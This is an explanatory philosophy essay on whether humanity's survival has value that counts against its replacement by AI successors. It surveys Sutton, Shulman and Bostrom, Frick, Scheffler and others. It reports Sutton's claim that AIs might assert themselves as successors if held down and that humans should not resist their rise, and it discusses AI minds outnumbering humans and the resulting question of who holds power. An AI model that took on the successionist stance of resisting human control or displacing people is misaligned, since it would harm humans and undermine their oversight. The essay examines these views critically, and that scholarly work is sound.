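# Does the value of humanity's survival count against replacement by AI?

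## Replacement by AI and the arguments for accepting it

Human extinction is the permanent end of the human species. Artificial intelligence raises the possibility that humans could disappear while artificial beings they created continue to exist, whereas discussions of extinction often assume that nothing of comparable worth would follow. These beings are called AI successors, and the outcome in which they continue without humans is called replacement. Whether replacement would be a loss, and what kind, depends on why humanity's survival matters.

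In one test case, people choose to have fewer and fewer children over several centuries. Nobody kills, coerces or deceives them, and the last of them die in old age after good lives. Only their AI successors remain. These AIs are conscious, their lives go very well, and they are valuers, meaning that they can care about things and treat those things as giving them reasons. A real extinction by AI would probably look nothing like this, since the scenarios that worry people most involve killing or dispossession. The case leaves out those wrongs so that anything still objectionable has to come from the disappearance of humans itself.

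Most familiar objections to extinction rest on welfarist reasons, which depend only on how well individuals' lives go. People would die early, or in fear, or would never get to live at all. In the test case nobody dies early. If the unlived lives of people who would have been born are a loss, the lives of the AI successors are a gain of the same kind, and perhaps a bigger one. An objection to the test case therefore seems to need a non-welfarist reason. Johann Frick and Samuel Scheffler have each offered one that might work. Frick argues that humanity has final value, which is the value a thing has for its own sake and not for its usefulness to anyone. Scheffler argues from people's attachment to the "collective afterlife", his name for the continued life of other human beings after one's own death.

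Terminal extinction is the permanent end of the human species, whether or not it has successors. Final extinction is terminal extinction with no successors. Replacement by AI would be terminal extinction but not final extinction, so it would avoid much of what people dread about extinction, such as a universe with no thought or joy left in it.

Successionism is the view that replacement by AI, or handing the world over to it, is acceptable or desirable. Émile Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects that the word obscures a wider wish. On Torres's account, many people in Silicon Valley want posthumans to take over from the biological species, but want those posthumans to be "extensions of us", meaning people who have enhanced their bodies, merged with machines or uploaded their minds to computers. They may firmly oppose successionism, in which newly built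 AI systems push humans aside, yet the biological species could end either way. Torres's evidence about particular people is partly inference. Torres concedes, for instance, that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, would probably never say in public that the species should die out. The distinction is still useful, because people who upload their minds may believe that they have survived, a belief nobody can hold about the test case, where the successors were never human.

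The view is also discussed outside philosophy. Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, quotes an October 2026 post in which Elon Musk called spreading superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main system. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus took Musk to be ready to replace humans with machines, though the post is compatible with humans surviving after superintelligence spreads.

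### Richard Sutton on succession

The best-known scientist to defend succession is Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award, computing's highest prize. He is a founder of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from reward by trial and error. Sutton gave a keynote called "AI Succession" at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference on July 7, 2023, according to his own list of talks, which is reproduced in the Korean blog post *Richard Sutton 리처드 서튼 교수가 말하는 AI와의 공존*. About two weeks earlier, he had presented related ideas at a conference in Toronto. Mohammad Rifat, in *What is the future of AI alignment?*, reports that Sutton called it arrogant to presume that human goals are best, and unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves. By Rifat's account, Sutton also said that some of these systems might be more like citizens than tools, that they might in time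 assert their place as our "successors" if humans held them down, and that humans should not resist their rise.

By 2025 the argument had a definite shape. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), he set it out in four steps:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single point of view, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
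3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence, but will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings around will inevitably gain resources and power.

He concluded that succession "to digital intelligence or augmented humans" is inevitable. He made the same four points in a speech in Shanghai that September, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025).

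The first step is meant to rule out a coordinated halt. It describes how divided people are today, and the argument needs those divisions to last and to prevent even a narrow agreement, but states that agree on little else have sometimes banned particular weapons by treaty. The argument depends most on the fourth step, which, even if true, is a claim about who holds power. Humans could lose control of the world and go on living in it for a very long time. To show that humans would be replaced, Sutton would need a further premise about what the new powers do with the people they have overtaken, and his inclusion of augmented humans suggests that he is not trying to prove so much. At the Toronto session, the Google vice president Blaise Agüera y Arcas remarked that history offers virtually no instance of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. Sutton agreed and said that he wanted approaches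 that avoid dominance. The remark offers limited reassurance, since humans have driven many species to extinction without setting out to exterminate them, often just by taking their land.

Whether succession would be good is a separate question from whether it is inevitable, and Sutton treats it as one. He told Patel that there are good and bad outcomes within the range of futures he thinks inevitable. Even the hostile commentary *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, which labels him a successionist, acknowledges this. Elsewhere he has linked the two claims more closely. In the abstract of *The future of AI*, a lecture at the University of California, Los Angeles, on February 10, 2026, Sutton (2026) wrote that one can see the arrival of AI as a major advance that the universe was bound to make, "in which case" people should embrace it "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".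 This inference is weak. Ageing is also inevitable, but few people are proud of it. Inevitability is a reason to shift effort from prevention to steering, but it does not make an outcome worth celebrating.

Sutton gave better support in the interview, where he described the creation of AI as the success of humans' efforts over thousands of years to understand their own minds. He then asked his listeners to take the point of view of the universe, whose history he divides into four great stages: dust, stars, planets with life, and now designed beings. Living things copy themselves without understanding how they work, whereas designed minds could be understood and so deliberately improved, and could design further minds in turn. He also thinks the present state of the world is "pretty bad" and humanity's record not especially good, which makes him readier than most to accept change, and he warned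 against feeling entitled because of having been here first.

Sutton's case for welcoming AI successors rests mostly on understanding, design and a place in cosmic history, and hardly at all on how well the successors' lives would go. Non-welfarist reasons can therefore be used to support replacement as well as humanity's survival. If a species can be valuable for its own sake, perhaps the arrival of a new kind of mind can be too. However, Sutton does not explain why a later stage of the universe should be better than an earlier one. The order of the stages does not show this, just as stars coming after dust is no reason to prefer stars.

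Sutton also compares AI with children. He told Patel that people can call AI systems "our offspring" and celebrate what they achieve, or decide that the systems are alien and be horrified. This feels like a choice to him, though he finds it odd that people could choose an attitude they hold so strongly. Patel replied that kinship settles very little, since Nazis were human and anyone who learned that the next generation would be Nazis would worry about handing power to them. In Patel's own version of the comparison, parents do not plan their children's careers but do try to give them sound values. Sutton asked whether there are any universal values to give, though he agreed that change should be voluntary. The comparison is also weaker for replacement than for succession in general, because children ordinarily join a world that still has other humans in it, and being proud of a child does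 not mean accepting that all other family lines will end.

### Super-beneficiaries and the division of resources

A welfarist argument for replacement needs some reason to think that AI successors would do more good with the world's resources than humans would. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom give one in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), where they argue that digital minds could be super-beneficiaries, beings that get far more welfare from a given amount of resources than a human does. The idea descends from the "utility monster", which Robert Nozick invented in 1974 as an objection to utilitarianism. The monster gains so much from whatever others give up that maximising utility would require sacrificing everyone to it.

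Shulman and Bostrom list nine ways such beings could come about. Some of these would work on almost any theory of welfare. Software can be copied quickly and cheaply, so digital minds could soon outnumber people. They may also cost less to sustain. If the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, that energy would support 120 times as many months of life. Computer hardware also switches millions of times faster than neurons fire, so a digital mind might live through thousands of subjective years in one year.

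Other routes depend on what welfare is. If it consists in pleasure, engineers could build minds without the boredom and tolerance that reduce human enjoyment, and perhaps with pleasures more intense than any human has felt. Shulman and Bostrom give an evolutionary reason for thinking that human pleasure falls short of what is possible. A few moments in a fire can prevent an animal from ever having more offspring, whereas no single meal or mating affects its reproduction as much, so evolution may have made the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures. If welfare consists in getting what one wants, designers could make minds with preferences that are very easy to satisfy, such as a wish that at least fourteen stars exist, or perhaps with unusually strong preferences. If it includes knowledge, friendship or achievement, digital minds could have these to a greater degree than humans can.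 The ninth route is size, since it would be a coincidence if minds on the human scale turned resources into welfare most efficiently.

The critique *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, written for the research consultancy Arb Research, finds several weak points in the list. Copying does not obviously belong there, because large numbers of digital minds would raise total welfare without making any one of them more efficient. A mind that never tires of one pleasure may never move on to anything else, which is a defect if a good life needs a balance of goods. The critique also questions whether some minds can feel more intense pleasures than others, and points out that the claim about cheap upkeep comes with little evidence. These objections weaken the list but do not defeat it, because the routes are largely independent and one large advantage would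 be enough. All the routes require that digital minds can have welfare, and Shulman and Bostrom assume that a suitably built AI could be conscious.

Shulman and Bostrom write that if super-beneficiaries already existed, a simple utilitarian would have to give them every resource and let humanity perish once it was no longer useful. They do not recommend this. They compare three policies: (A) all resources go to humans; (B) all go to super-beneficiaries; (C) super-beneficiaries get 99.99% and humans 0.01%. Under total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the sum of welfare, (C) is about 99.99% as good as (B). They suggest that (C) may also be 90% or more as good as (A) from an ordinary human point of view, because an economy of digital minds would be so rich that a ten-thousandth of it would far exceed everything humans own today.

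The second figure is much less secure than the first. In its critique, Arb Research points out that Shulman and Bostrom never derive it, and guesses that they have diminishing returns in mind. On that view, once people are very well off, more resources add little to their lives. But Bostrom's earlier essay *Astronomical Waste* allowed that future technology might give humans new, resource-intensive ways to reach very high levels of well-being. In that case, a small share of resources would leave them with much less well-being than they could otherwise have.

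A calculation illustrates the dependence. Suppose that welfare is proportional to resources, and that AI successors get 1,000 times as much welfare from each unit of resources as humans do. Let one unit of welfare be the amount humans would have if they kept all the resources.

| Division of resources | Human welfare | Successors' welfare | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to humans | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| All to AI successors | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
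| 0.1% to humans, 99.9% to AI successors | 0.001 | 999 | 999.001 |

Keeping humans on a 0.1% share lowers total welfare by 0.999 units. This is only about 0.1% of the total, but it is also nearly all the welfare in the human-only world. A total utilitarian who thinks that world is worth having must therefore regard the loss as almost as large as that world's whole value, because a loss counts in full however small a fraction of the total it is. Humans also do badly, since with no diminishing returns they get a thousandth of the welfare they could have had, far less than 90%. The small percentage will therefore persuade people who already give humanity's survival some weight of its own, and people who are unsure whether they should, but it gives a convinced total utilitarian no reason to stop short of replacement.

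Shulman and Bostrom's own reasons for sharing fit this reading. They want to make (A) and (B) less likely and (C) more likely, both as a hedge against moral error and out of respect for the range of views that people hold. They add that compromise makes sense strategically and as realism about power. Their paper supplies much of the material for a successionist argument, but it would be a mistake to class them as successionists, because the future they favour contains a flourishing human population alongside the digital one. They do not claim that the value of humanity's survival outweighs what the super-beneficiaries could do with the resources, and they are wary of special privileges for humans, asking whether these would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy. They defend spending some resources on protecting humans by analogy with other expensive minorities that most people think it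 acceptable to protect, including the elderly, white rhinos and the British Royal Family.

Sharing also has to last, which Shulman and Bostrom regard as the harder problem, since humans would be relying on an agreement with minds that outnumber and outpace them. They suggest, among other things, creating a large majority of digital minds that want to keep the arrangement going, and they discuss whether it would be wrong to engineer such preferences. Torres thinks coexistence of this general kind is totally implausible, at least between humans and posthumans, because posthumans would have no use for humans and would want what humans consume. That prediction would fail if designers could choose the posthumans' motives.

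### A reply on behalf of humans

A 2024 reply tries to show that a welfarist can do more than tolerate humans as a hedge that uses few resources. It starts with a case that makes this hard to show. In a world of 100 happy humans, the resources that support one human could instead support ten super-beneficiaries, each with 100 times the human's well-being. Replacing one human with ten super-beneficiaries raises both total and average well-being. Theswap is also an improvement under prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to benefits for the worse off, because the newcomers are more numerous and all better off than the person they replace. If each swap improves the world, then the best world, reached after 100 swaps, has no humans. Some philosophers hold that an outcome can be better only if it is better for somebody, and they can deny that any swap is an improvement. But they cannot say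 that a swap makes the world worse, so they have no objection to a world without humans.

The author's way out, called group prioritarianism, applies the extra weight to groups instead of individuals. Add up the well-being of each group, pass each sum through a function *g* that rises more and more slowly, and then add the results:

goodness = *g*(well-being of super-beneficiaries) + *g*(well-being of humans)

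The motivation for group prioritarianism is fairness between groups and a common intuition about diversity. Suppose a nature reserve would let 100 polar bears live with 5 units of well-being each per year, while a shopping mall on the same land would wipe them out and give 1,000 people one extra unit each. The mall produces twice as much well-being, but many people would still save the bears. Group prioritarianism can support that choice without treating diversity as valuable in itself, because well-being counts for more when it goes to the group that has less.

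If *g* is the square root and super-beneficiaries are 1,000 times as efficient, the best division gives humans about 0.1% of resources, the same share as in the table. Full replacement then scores √1,000, or about 31.62, while the shared world scores √999 + √0.001, or about 31.64, so full replacement is now slightly worse. If super-beneficiaries are 10,000 times as efficient, the human share drops to 0.01%, matching Shulman and Bostrom's policy (C). If *g* is a logarithm instead, the best division is roughly equal. Humanity's share depends almost entirely on the choice of *g*, and the intuitions behind the theory do not determine which *g* to use.

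The theory works only if humans and super-beneficiaries count as separate groups. If every individual is a group, it becomes ordinary prioritarianism, and if everyone belongs to a single group, it becomes a standard view that favours full replacement. The author answers that a difference between groups matters when it explains a large gap in well-being, as the difference between humans and super-beneficiaries would. That is reasonable, but it protects humans only because they are the worse-off group. The same reasoning could protect insects against humans, as the author discusses. The theory also counts past well-being, which the author defends because it helps make sense of reparations. This could work against humanity. If people had already enjoyed as much well-being as their 0.1% share would bring, the square-root version would give all remaining resources to the super-beneficiaries.

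It is also doubtful that the reply is strictly welfarist, since its verdicts depend on which group a life belongs to as well as on how well the life goes. The author counts the view as welfarist because it treats only well-being as valuable. The author offers it to persuade people who accept no other value, and grants that there may be others, which humanity's replacement would destroy.

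## Frick's argument from the final value of humanity

Johann Frick proposes that humanity itself is one of those further values. Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, asks what moral reasons people have to ensure that humanity lasts, and compares two answers. On the answer he rejects, people should keep humanity going because it is better for more happy lives to be lived. On the one he favours, sustaining humanity is the appropriate response to its final value. His argument has five steps:

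1. The reason to preserve humanity is not that doing so adds happy lives to the world.
2. Humanity has final value.
3. Valuing something for its own sake includes seeing a reason to preserve it.
4. Humanity lasts only if each generation produces and raises another.
5. Each generation therefore has a reason to keep humanity going, though other reasons can defeat it.

Step 1 draws on the intuition of neutrality, the thought that adding a person with a good life makes the world neither better nor worse. Few people think that a couple ought to have a child just because the child would be happy. This step also weakens the case for replacement. If the happiness of a possible human is no reason to create that human, the happiness of a possible AI is no reason to create the AI. There is then much less reason to create super-beneficiaries, though their welfare would still matter once they existed.

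The intuition also creates a problem for Frick. John Broome objects that neutrality is "greedy", because a large neutral addition can cancel out the value of a good one. If humanity's survival brings something valuable but also adds billions of neutral lives, the whole may be no better than extinction. Frick discusses this objection, but Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, thinks it is still an obstacle to concluding that survival is better all things considered. Step 5 makes a weaker claim, since people can have a reason to do something even if it doesn't make the world better overall.

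Frick assumes step 2 without arguing for it. To make it plausible, he points to what humans can do: use complex language, reason, respond to moral considerations, create and enjoy art, music and science, and understand themselves as having a history. Mogensen doubts that this is enough, because humans are also capable of profound evil, and something with some valuable features may not be worth preserving overall. Robert Nozick wrote that after the Holocaust the end of humankind would no longer be a special tragedy. Mogensen adds that people who want to conserve valuable things should be appalled by how many other species humans have wiped out. These doubts have some force, especially if AI successors would behave better. But people do not usually let a language die because its speakers committed atrocities, and humanity's record may likewise be a reason to reform humanity rather than let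 it end.

### Cherishing and replacing

Step 3 draws on an idea from the philosopher G. A. Cohen. In *Rescuing conservatism*, Cohen (2011) defends a bias towards keeping what is valuable, even when something more valuable could replace it. People can sensibly value a tool until something better comes along, but nobody can cherish a thing that way, because cherishing it means caring about that thing and not just about the amount of value it contains. A museum that happily destroyed a fine statue to make a slightly better one would be valuing the statue only for the beauty it contains.

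If Cohen is right, people who cherish humanity would have a reason to keep it even if AI successors were wiser, kinder and happier. If it were replaced, they would lose something that the successors' merits did not make up for. A successionist would then have to show more than that the successors would be better than humans.

The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Finding Oneself in the Other*, the book containing Cohen's essay, points out that Cohen's bias is not absolute. The bias is most convincing when the replacement is only somewhat better, whereas the case for super-beneficiaries rests on enormous gains. It also protects whatever valuable things already exist, so it favours humanity alone only until someone builds AI successors. After that it protects the successors too, which makes it a better argument for coexistence than for getting rid of them.

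In *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, Nebel (2021) questions whether we always have reason to preserve what has final value. A chalk drawing on a pavement may be valuable for its own sake, but nobody has reason to make it last for ever. A pleasant sensation is good in itself, yet people would exchange it for a more pleasant one. Step 3 is therefore false as a rule about everything with final value, and Frick needs to explain why humanity is more like a cathedral than a chalk drawing.

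Nebel offers one possible explanation. He argues that people should preserve a thing worth caring about for its own sake when lasting longer would be good for that thing. Lasting longer can be good for a friendship, and perhaps for humanity. Nebel also draws on the common view that coming into existence doesn't make a thing better off, because if it had never existed, there would have been nothing to be worse off. Concern for humanity's good would then give a reason to preserve it, but concern for the good of AI successors would give no reason to create them. This explanation works only if humanity has a good of its own, distinct from the good of individual humans, and Nebel leaves open which things have a good.

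### White rhinoceroses and jazz

Lenman (2002), in *On becoming extinct*, argues that from an impersonal point of view it does not matter when humanity disappears. He points out that even if it is good that there are white rhinoceroses, it does not follow that the world would be better with ever more of them alive at once. He then asks why larger numbers spread over more time should add value if larger numbers at one time do not. Similarly, a person can be glad that jazz exists without thinking that each extra century of it would improve the history of the world.

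Frick replies that people can cherish, protect, respect or savour something without wanting more instances of it. Someone who cares about white rhinoceroses wants the species to continue, and a healthy population of modest size would satisfy them. Someone who loves jazz hopes that people will go on playing it, but need not want more concerts tonight. Frick holds that people have reason to want the "ongoing instantiation of the universal", meaning that things of the valuable kind continue to exist, whichever individuals they are.

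Frick's argument explains why a person who values humanity would care how long it lasts rather than how many people are alive at once. It does not refute Lenman, who accepts that people can reasonably want successors for local and personal reasons, such as the hope that someone will remember them and their work. It is still disputed whether humanity's value gives everyone a reason to preserve it, or only those who happen to care.

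### Which universal?

A universal is a kind or property that many individual things can share. If the universal that matters is the human species, replacement ends it. If it is rational, moral and cultural life, AI successors might be new instances of it, and replacement would then continue what Frick wants to preserve.

The capacities that Frick lists need not favour the broader reading, even though AI successors could have them all, because a thing is distinct from the features that make it valuable. A cathedral may be valuable because of its proportions and stained glass, but if it burns down, building another elsewhere with finer proportions and better glass does not bring it back. Similarly, even if humanity is valuable because of its capacities, what people should preserve could be humanity itself rather than those capacities.

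This distinction blocks the quick inference that anything with the same capacities would do, but it does not show that only humans would do. A cathedral is a particular object, whereas humanity is a kind, and a kind survives the replacement of its members, as a species does when young rhinoceroses take over from old ones. Cohen's point can still apply to kinds. Nebel suggests that if people lost the capacity for sexual pleasure and gained greater intellectual pleasure, the loss would be regrettable in its own right, even if they felt better overall. People can therefore cherish a particular kind of life as well as a particular object, but they still have to decide how narrowly to define the kind.

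Near the end of his paper, Frick describes a case in which human generations follow one another without ever meeting, and each starts from nothing, with no knowledge that earlier people existed. The species survives, but Frick thinks "a lot of what we mean by 'humanity' is lost". The survival of the species is therefore not enough to preserve all that we mean by the word. What is missing seems to be a shared history, in which knowledge and projects pass from one generation to the next.

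AI successors could supply that element. They might study human history, finish scientific work that humans began and keep playing human music. In that respect they would continue humanity better than Frick's isolated generations do. But the case does not show that a shared history is enough without the species, since both could be necessary. Frick leaves the posthuman question open, so he gives no verdict on AI.

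Mogensen thinks that someone who wants to conserve humanity will naturally define it by mental and physical similarity to people alive now. On that definition, radically alien descendants of humans would not count as humanity, but digital copies of human minds, with human psychologies and virtual human bodies, might. Most newly designed AI successors would not count, although similarity comes in degrees and some might come close.

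### Finneron-Burns and human bodies

Elizabeth Finneron-Burns (2024), in *‘Humanity’*, argues that Frick's reply to Lenman conflates humanity with individual humans. People can respect the value of the Great Sphinx without building more sphinxes. But humans die, so if respecting the value of humans never required creating more of them, it would permit extinction. Frick told her that he does not intend this conclusion. She compares humanity to a forest: preserving a forest requires planting new trees as the old ones die, but not planting other forests.

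The comparison strengthens Frick's position by showing how a reason to preserve something can require new individuals without requiring a larger number of them. It also raises the same problem about the universal. If foresters replace each dying oak with a pine, there will always be a forest, but eventually there will be no oak wood. Someone who wants to preserve "the forest" therefore has to say whether they mean a forest of any kind or an oak wood.

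Finneron-Burns tests the options with several cases. In one, a virus destroys everyone's ability to reason, and the species lives on without complex language, art or science. She thinks many people would say that humanity had ended. In another, people upload their minds to machines, or AI becomes conscious, and no biological humans remain. The machines reason, make discoveries, have a culture and flourish. Humanity has survived if it consists of those abilities and achievements, and also on the broad definitions that Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord use. She notes that Derek Shiller went further in 2017 and argued that people should engineer humanity's extinction to free resources for artificial beings with better lives.

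She rejects this way of defining humanity, but recognises that anyone who insists on human bodies has to explain why they matter. Her explanation draws on Bernard Williams's distinction between what matters from the point of view of the cosmos and what matters to us. Whether humans or robots wrote the symphonies would make no difference from the first point of view, but it may matter to humans, because they feel kinship with their own kind. She concludes that humanity consists of "human bodies with reason, culture, and flourishing", and that replacement by uploads or AI would therefore end it.

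This justification is incomplete. Finneron-Burns supports her definition by saying that it reflects what many people value about humanity, and the appeal to kinship describes an attachment that many people have. Neither shows that people without the attachment are mistaken. Cohen distinguishes valuing something as the particular thing it is from valuing it for its special relation to oneself. Frick needs the first kind of value, which everyone has reason to respect, but kinship supplies only the second. Richard Sutton, who invites people to see AI systems as their offspring, could reply that feelings of kinship can expand to include AI systems.

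Williams would question the demand for a further justification. In his essay *The Human Prejudice*, he imagined aliens who threaten humanity. He thought only one question would then be left to ask, which Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011) quotes: "Which side are you on?" He warned that people who want every part of human life "justified before a higher court" will end in self-deception or self-hatred. If there is no cosmic point of view, no such court exists, and people need not apologise for caring about their own species.

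However, critics can also argue from a human point of view. The teaching notes *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)* object that it is also a human judgement that humans are not more important than other beings, and ask which group loyalties are acceptable, given that loyalty to a race is not. Julian Savulescu argues that Williams underestimates how closely favouring one's species resembles racism, while Christopher Grau defends Williams against him in *A Sensible Speciesism?*. One difference from racism is that wanting one's own kind to continue need not involve treating anyone else badly. A family can hope to have descendants without thinking less of its neighbours. This makes the attachment permissible, but Finneron-Burns needs more than that if everyone is to have a reason to share it.

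Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, argues that people become attached to things that form part of their lives, and that the pain of severing an attachment is a reason to favour those things over things nobody is attached to. This would be a reason against replacing humanity as long as some people would suffer from its ending. But the pain of the last few generations is a matter of welfare, and the welfare of a vast population of AI successors could outweigh it.

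Finneron-Burns holds that a future in which intelligent life continues without humans is no better than human extinction. This does not follow from her definition, because even if AI successors are not part of humanity, their happiness and discoveries may still be good.

### How much is humanity's final value worth?

Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, objects to all "additional value views", on which humanity's existence has value beyond the welfare of the people in it. He compares final extinction with possible human futures in which each life is either barely worth living (+1) or barely not worth living (−1). He imagines indefinitely many future lives, but 1,000 are enough to illustrate the argument. If all 1,000 are worth living, it is better for humanity to continue. If none are, total welfare is −1,000, and Fanciullo expects even Frick to prefer extinction.

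If one good life in an even split becomes bad, total welfare falls from zero to −2. If humanity's final value does not make this future better than extinction, it affects the comparison only when welfare is exactly zero, and seems hardly worth believing in. If it does make this future better, it must outweigh a deficit of 2 but not one of 1,000, and Fanciullo sees no principled way to set the cutoff between them.

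A defender could say that some of these futures and extinction are "imprecisely equal", as Einstein and Bach may be in genius. Neither was the greater genius, and one more paper by Einstein would not have changed that. But the future must become definitely worse than extinction at some point, and that point looks just as arbitrary. Fanciullo admits that he has not proved additional value views false, because there may be a correct point that nobody knows how to find. Most people who care about more than one thing don't know exactly when one outweighs another. They can still be right to value a cathedral even though nobody can say exactly how many broken arms would be as bad as losing it.

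There is a better reply to the charge that humanity's final value would hardly matter. Frick says that the reason is to ensure that humanity survives in a flourishing state, and not that it "grimly soldiers on". Its final value could therefore be large when people flourish and shrink to nothing as their lives cease to be worth living. A view of this kind would agree with a purely welfarist one in every comparison with final extinction, yet the two could disagree sharply about replacement, as these invented figures show:

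| Outcome | Total welfare | Humanity's final value | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans flourish without AI successors | 100 | 500 | 600 |
| AI successors replace humans | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| Final extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Replacement ranks best on welfare alone, but human survival ranks best once humanity's final value is included. Final extinction ranks last either way, so Fanciullo's comparisons would not reveal the difference. The table favors humanity by assigning no final value to the AI successors, even though beings with all the capacities on Frick's list would seem to deserve some.

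Fanciullo's question about weight still needs an answer. The sum would favor replacement if the successors' welfare were 4,000 instead of 400, and the figure of 500 that sets the threshold is made up. Mogensen points out that conserving valuable things is primarily a way of responding to them, not a method of ranking outcomes, so Frick need not accept such a sum. But Frick would still need to say when other reasons override the reason to preserve humanity, and he does not say how strong that reason is.

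## Scheffler's argument from attachment to the human future

Frick's argument does not settle what reason people have to preserve humanity if they feel no attachment to it. Scheffler (2012), in his Tanner Lectures, *The Afterlife*, starts from that attachment. He argues that a great deal of what people care about depends on others living after them, far more than they notice.

Scheffler asks his audience to suppose that they will live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after they die. He thinks few people would be indifferent just because they wouldn't be there to see it, so people must care about more than their own experiences. He also thinks few would respond by adding up the good and bad consequences, even though the asteroid would end torture and genocide as well as love and joy. He expects that most would be deeply dismayed, partly because valuing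 something normally includes wanting it to last.

In a footnote, Scheffler considers whether the dismay reflects an implicit judgment that human existence has so much impersonal value that any outcome with human life is better than every outcome without it. He finds that implausible. His argument therefore does not support the claim that a world with humans is always better than one where only AI successors flourish. It concerns what matters to people and what their other values depend on.

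The doomsday scenario combines the end of humanity with the sudden, early deaths of one's surviving children and friends, which would be horrifying even if the rest of humanity survived. To remove those early deaths, Scheffler uses P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which nobody has given birth for more than twenty-five years. In this infertility scenario, everyone alive can still have a normal lifespan. James imagined apathy and despair spreading anyway, and Scheffler finds this believable. Particular nations and traditions still end, so the case does not exclude every special loyalty, but much of the dismay seems to be about strangers who will never be born.

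Scheffler infers from this that people in an infertile world would lose confidence in the value of many activities, see less reason to pursue them and care less about how they went. He calls this the "afterlife conjecture". Exceptions would include the wish to be free of severe pain and probably friendship. Knowing that everyone now alive will die has no comparable effect on people.

The conjecture is a prediction about people's attitudes. It doesn't settle whether their activities would really be worth less, since people could lose heart by mistake. Scheffler thinks such a mistake is unlikely with cancer research but is less sure about scholarship, such as a historian's work on the Bulgarian military. He speaks only for himself and those who share his attitudes, and the evidence so far is a novel and readers' guesses about how they would react. In reply, the philosopher Susan Wolf argued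 that people could still find value in their lives without any future generations.

People might also despair for a selfish reason, because the youngest would grow old with nobody to feed or nurse them. Scheffler responds by imagining that the last generation has "thoughtfully preprogrammed caregiver robots", and he thinks people would still see their situation as catastrophic. The example does not test whether AI successors could stand in for future humans, because Scheffler includes the robots only to remove the worry about old age. He does not suggest that they value anything, or that they would carry on anyone's work after the last patient died.

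### Hiller's objection

Hiller (2023), in *Valuing the “Afterlife”*, attacks one of Scheffler's most striking conclusions, that in some respects the existence of future strangers matters more to people than their own survival. In the infertility scenario, everyone now alive will die and nobody will follow them. Hiller illustrates the problem with invented values:

| People now alive live on indefinitely | Future generations exist | Value to people now |
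|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 11,000 |
| No | Yes | 10,000 |
| No | No | 100 |
| Yes | No | Unknown |

People lose 1,000 units of value when they give up their own indefinite survival, and another 9,900 when they then give up future generations. This shows that future generations are far more important only if the two values simply add up. Hiller compares a traveller who sets out across a desert with a dozen apples, a dozen oranges and no water. She can safely lose the apples, but she will die if she then loses the oranges. The oranges are no more valuable than the apples, because she could just as safely have lost the oranges first. People might likewise be content with either their own indefinite survival or a line of successors, and despair only at having neither. Hiller suspects that many would choose their own survival.

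His objection barely weakens the case against replacement, which doesn't depend on the claim that people care more about future strangers than about themselves. People can mind the end of humanity a great deal and still mind their own deaths more. However, the infertility scenario has a similar flaw that does matter here, because it removes future humans and all other future valuers at once. People's dismay at the scenario therefore cannot show whether they would mind losing humans if other valuers remained.

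### A third scenario, with AI successors

A third scenario, devised for this question rather than taken from Scheffler, separates the two losses. Everyone is infertile, as in James's novel, and nobody dies early. But the last humans know that AI successors will follow them, and that these successors can value things, know human history, and will probably last a very long time.

Danaher presents a similar thought experiment in *Why we should create artificial offspring*. Suppose the next generation will consist entirely of artificial beings with roughly human outlooks, and a catastrophe will wipe them out thirty days after the reader's death. He expects readers to feel as much dismay as in the original case, and concludes that people can be equally invested in artificial successors. This conclusion is too strong, because someone could be dismayed at losing AI successors when nobody else is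 coming and still think them a poor substitute for human beings. The third scenario instead concerns how much of the loss of humans AI successors would make up for, which depends on what a person is doing with their life.

If AI replaced humanity, goal-directed work would keep its point when the successors shared the need it serves. Scheffler's main example is cancer research, whose value lies mostly in the suffering and death it would prevent. AI successors would not get cancer, so they would have no use for a cure. Danaher imagines his artificial offspring as largely free of disease and counts this as an advantage, but it would also deprive medical research of much of its point. Scheffler's other example, making structures safe in earthquakes, would keep more of its point, because AI successors would presumably have buildings and machines to protect. Pure science may keep the most, since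 they could finish the work and care about the answer.

Art needs an audience, and AI successors would be one if they could be moved by a song or a novel rather than merely store it. An author who writes about childbirth or growing old may doubt that AI readers would understand, but human readers already enjoy books about lives very unlike their own.

Whether AI successors would be continuing human traditions depends largely on why they practise them. Scheffler describes traditions as practices for preserving what people value beyond a single lifetime, with each generation acting as custodian for the next. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) suggest that humanoid robots could preserve and hand down human value by imitating people's salient characteristics. Imitation would keep a tradition's outward form. But if the robots lit candles for the dead only because humans used to, the last human mourners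 could reasonably feel that the custom would die with them, whereas robots that grieved would be carrying it on.

Loyalty to a group is the hardest to satisfy. A religion that welcomes converts might come to have AI members, so someone who had devoted their life to it could hope it would survive. But a people that defines itself by shared ancestry would end with its last human member, even if AI successors carefully preserved its language and songs.

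Restoring the point of people's work might not lessen the main loss. Metz (2016), in *Reasons of Meaning to Abhor the End of the Human Race*, argues that the end of humanity is so terrible because people are attached to humanity, not because they would lose the chance to contribute to its future. If he is right, a physicist in the third scenario could be glad that someone would read her papers and still grieve for humanity.

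Scheffler briefly addresses the question himself in another footnote, where he imagines a new species of nonhuman persons suddenly emerging as humans die out. He writes that they might be "some consolation", depending on what they were like and how their history was related to that of humans. But he doubts that they would seem just as good, partly because they would not give people "a personalized relation to the future". He thinks people want the world after their death to be more like a party they had to leave early than a gathering of strangers. They can see it that way when they think of the friends, relatives and communities who will still be there and will remember them.

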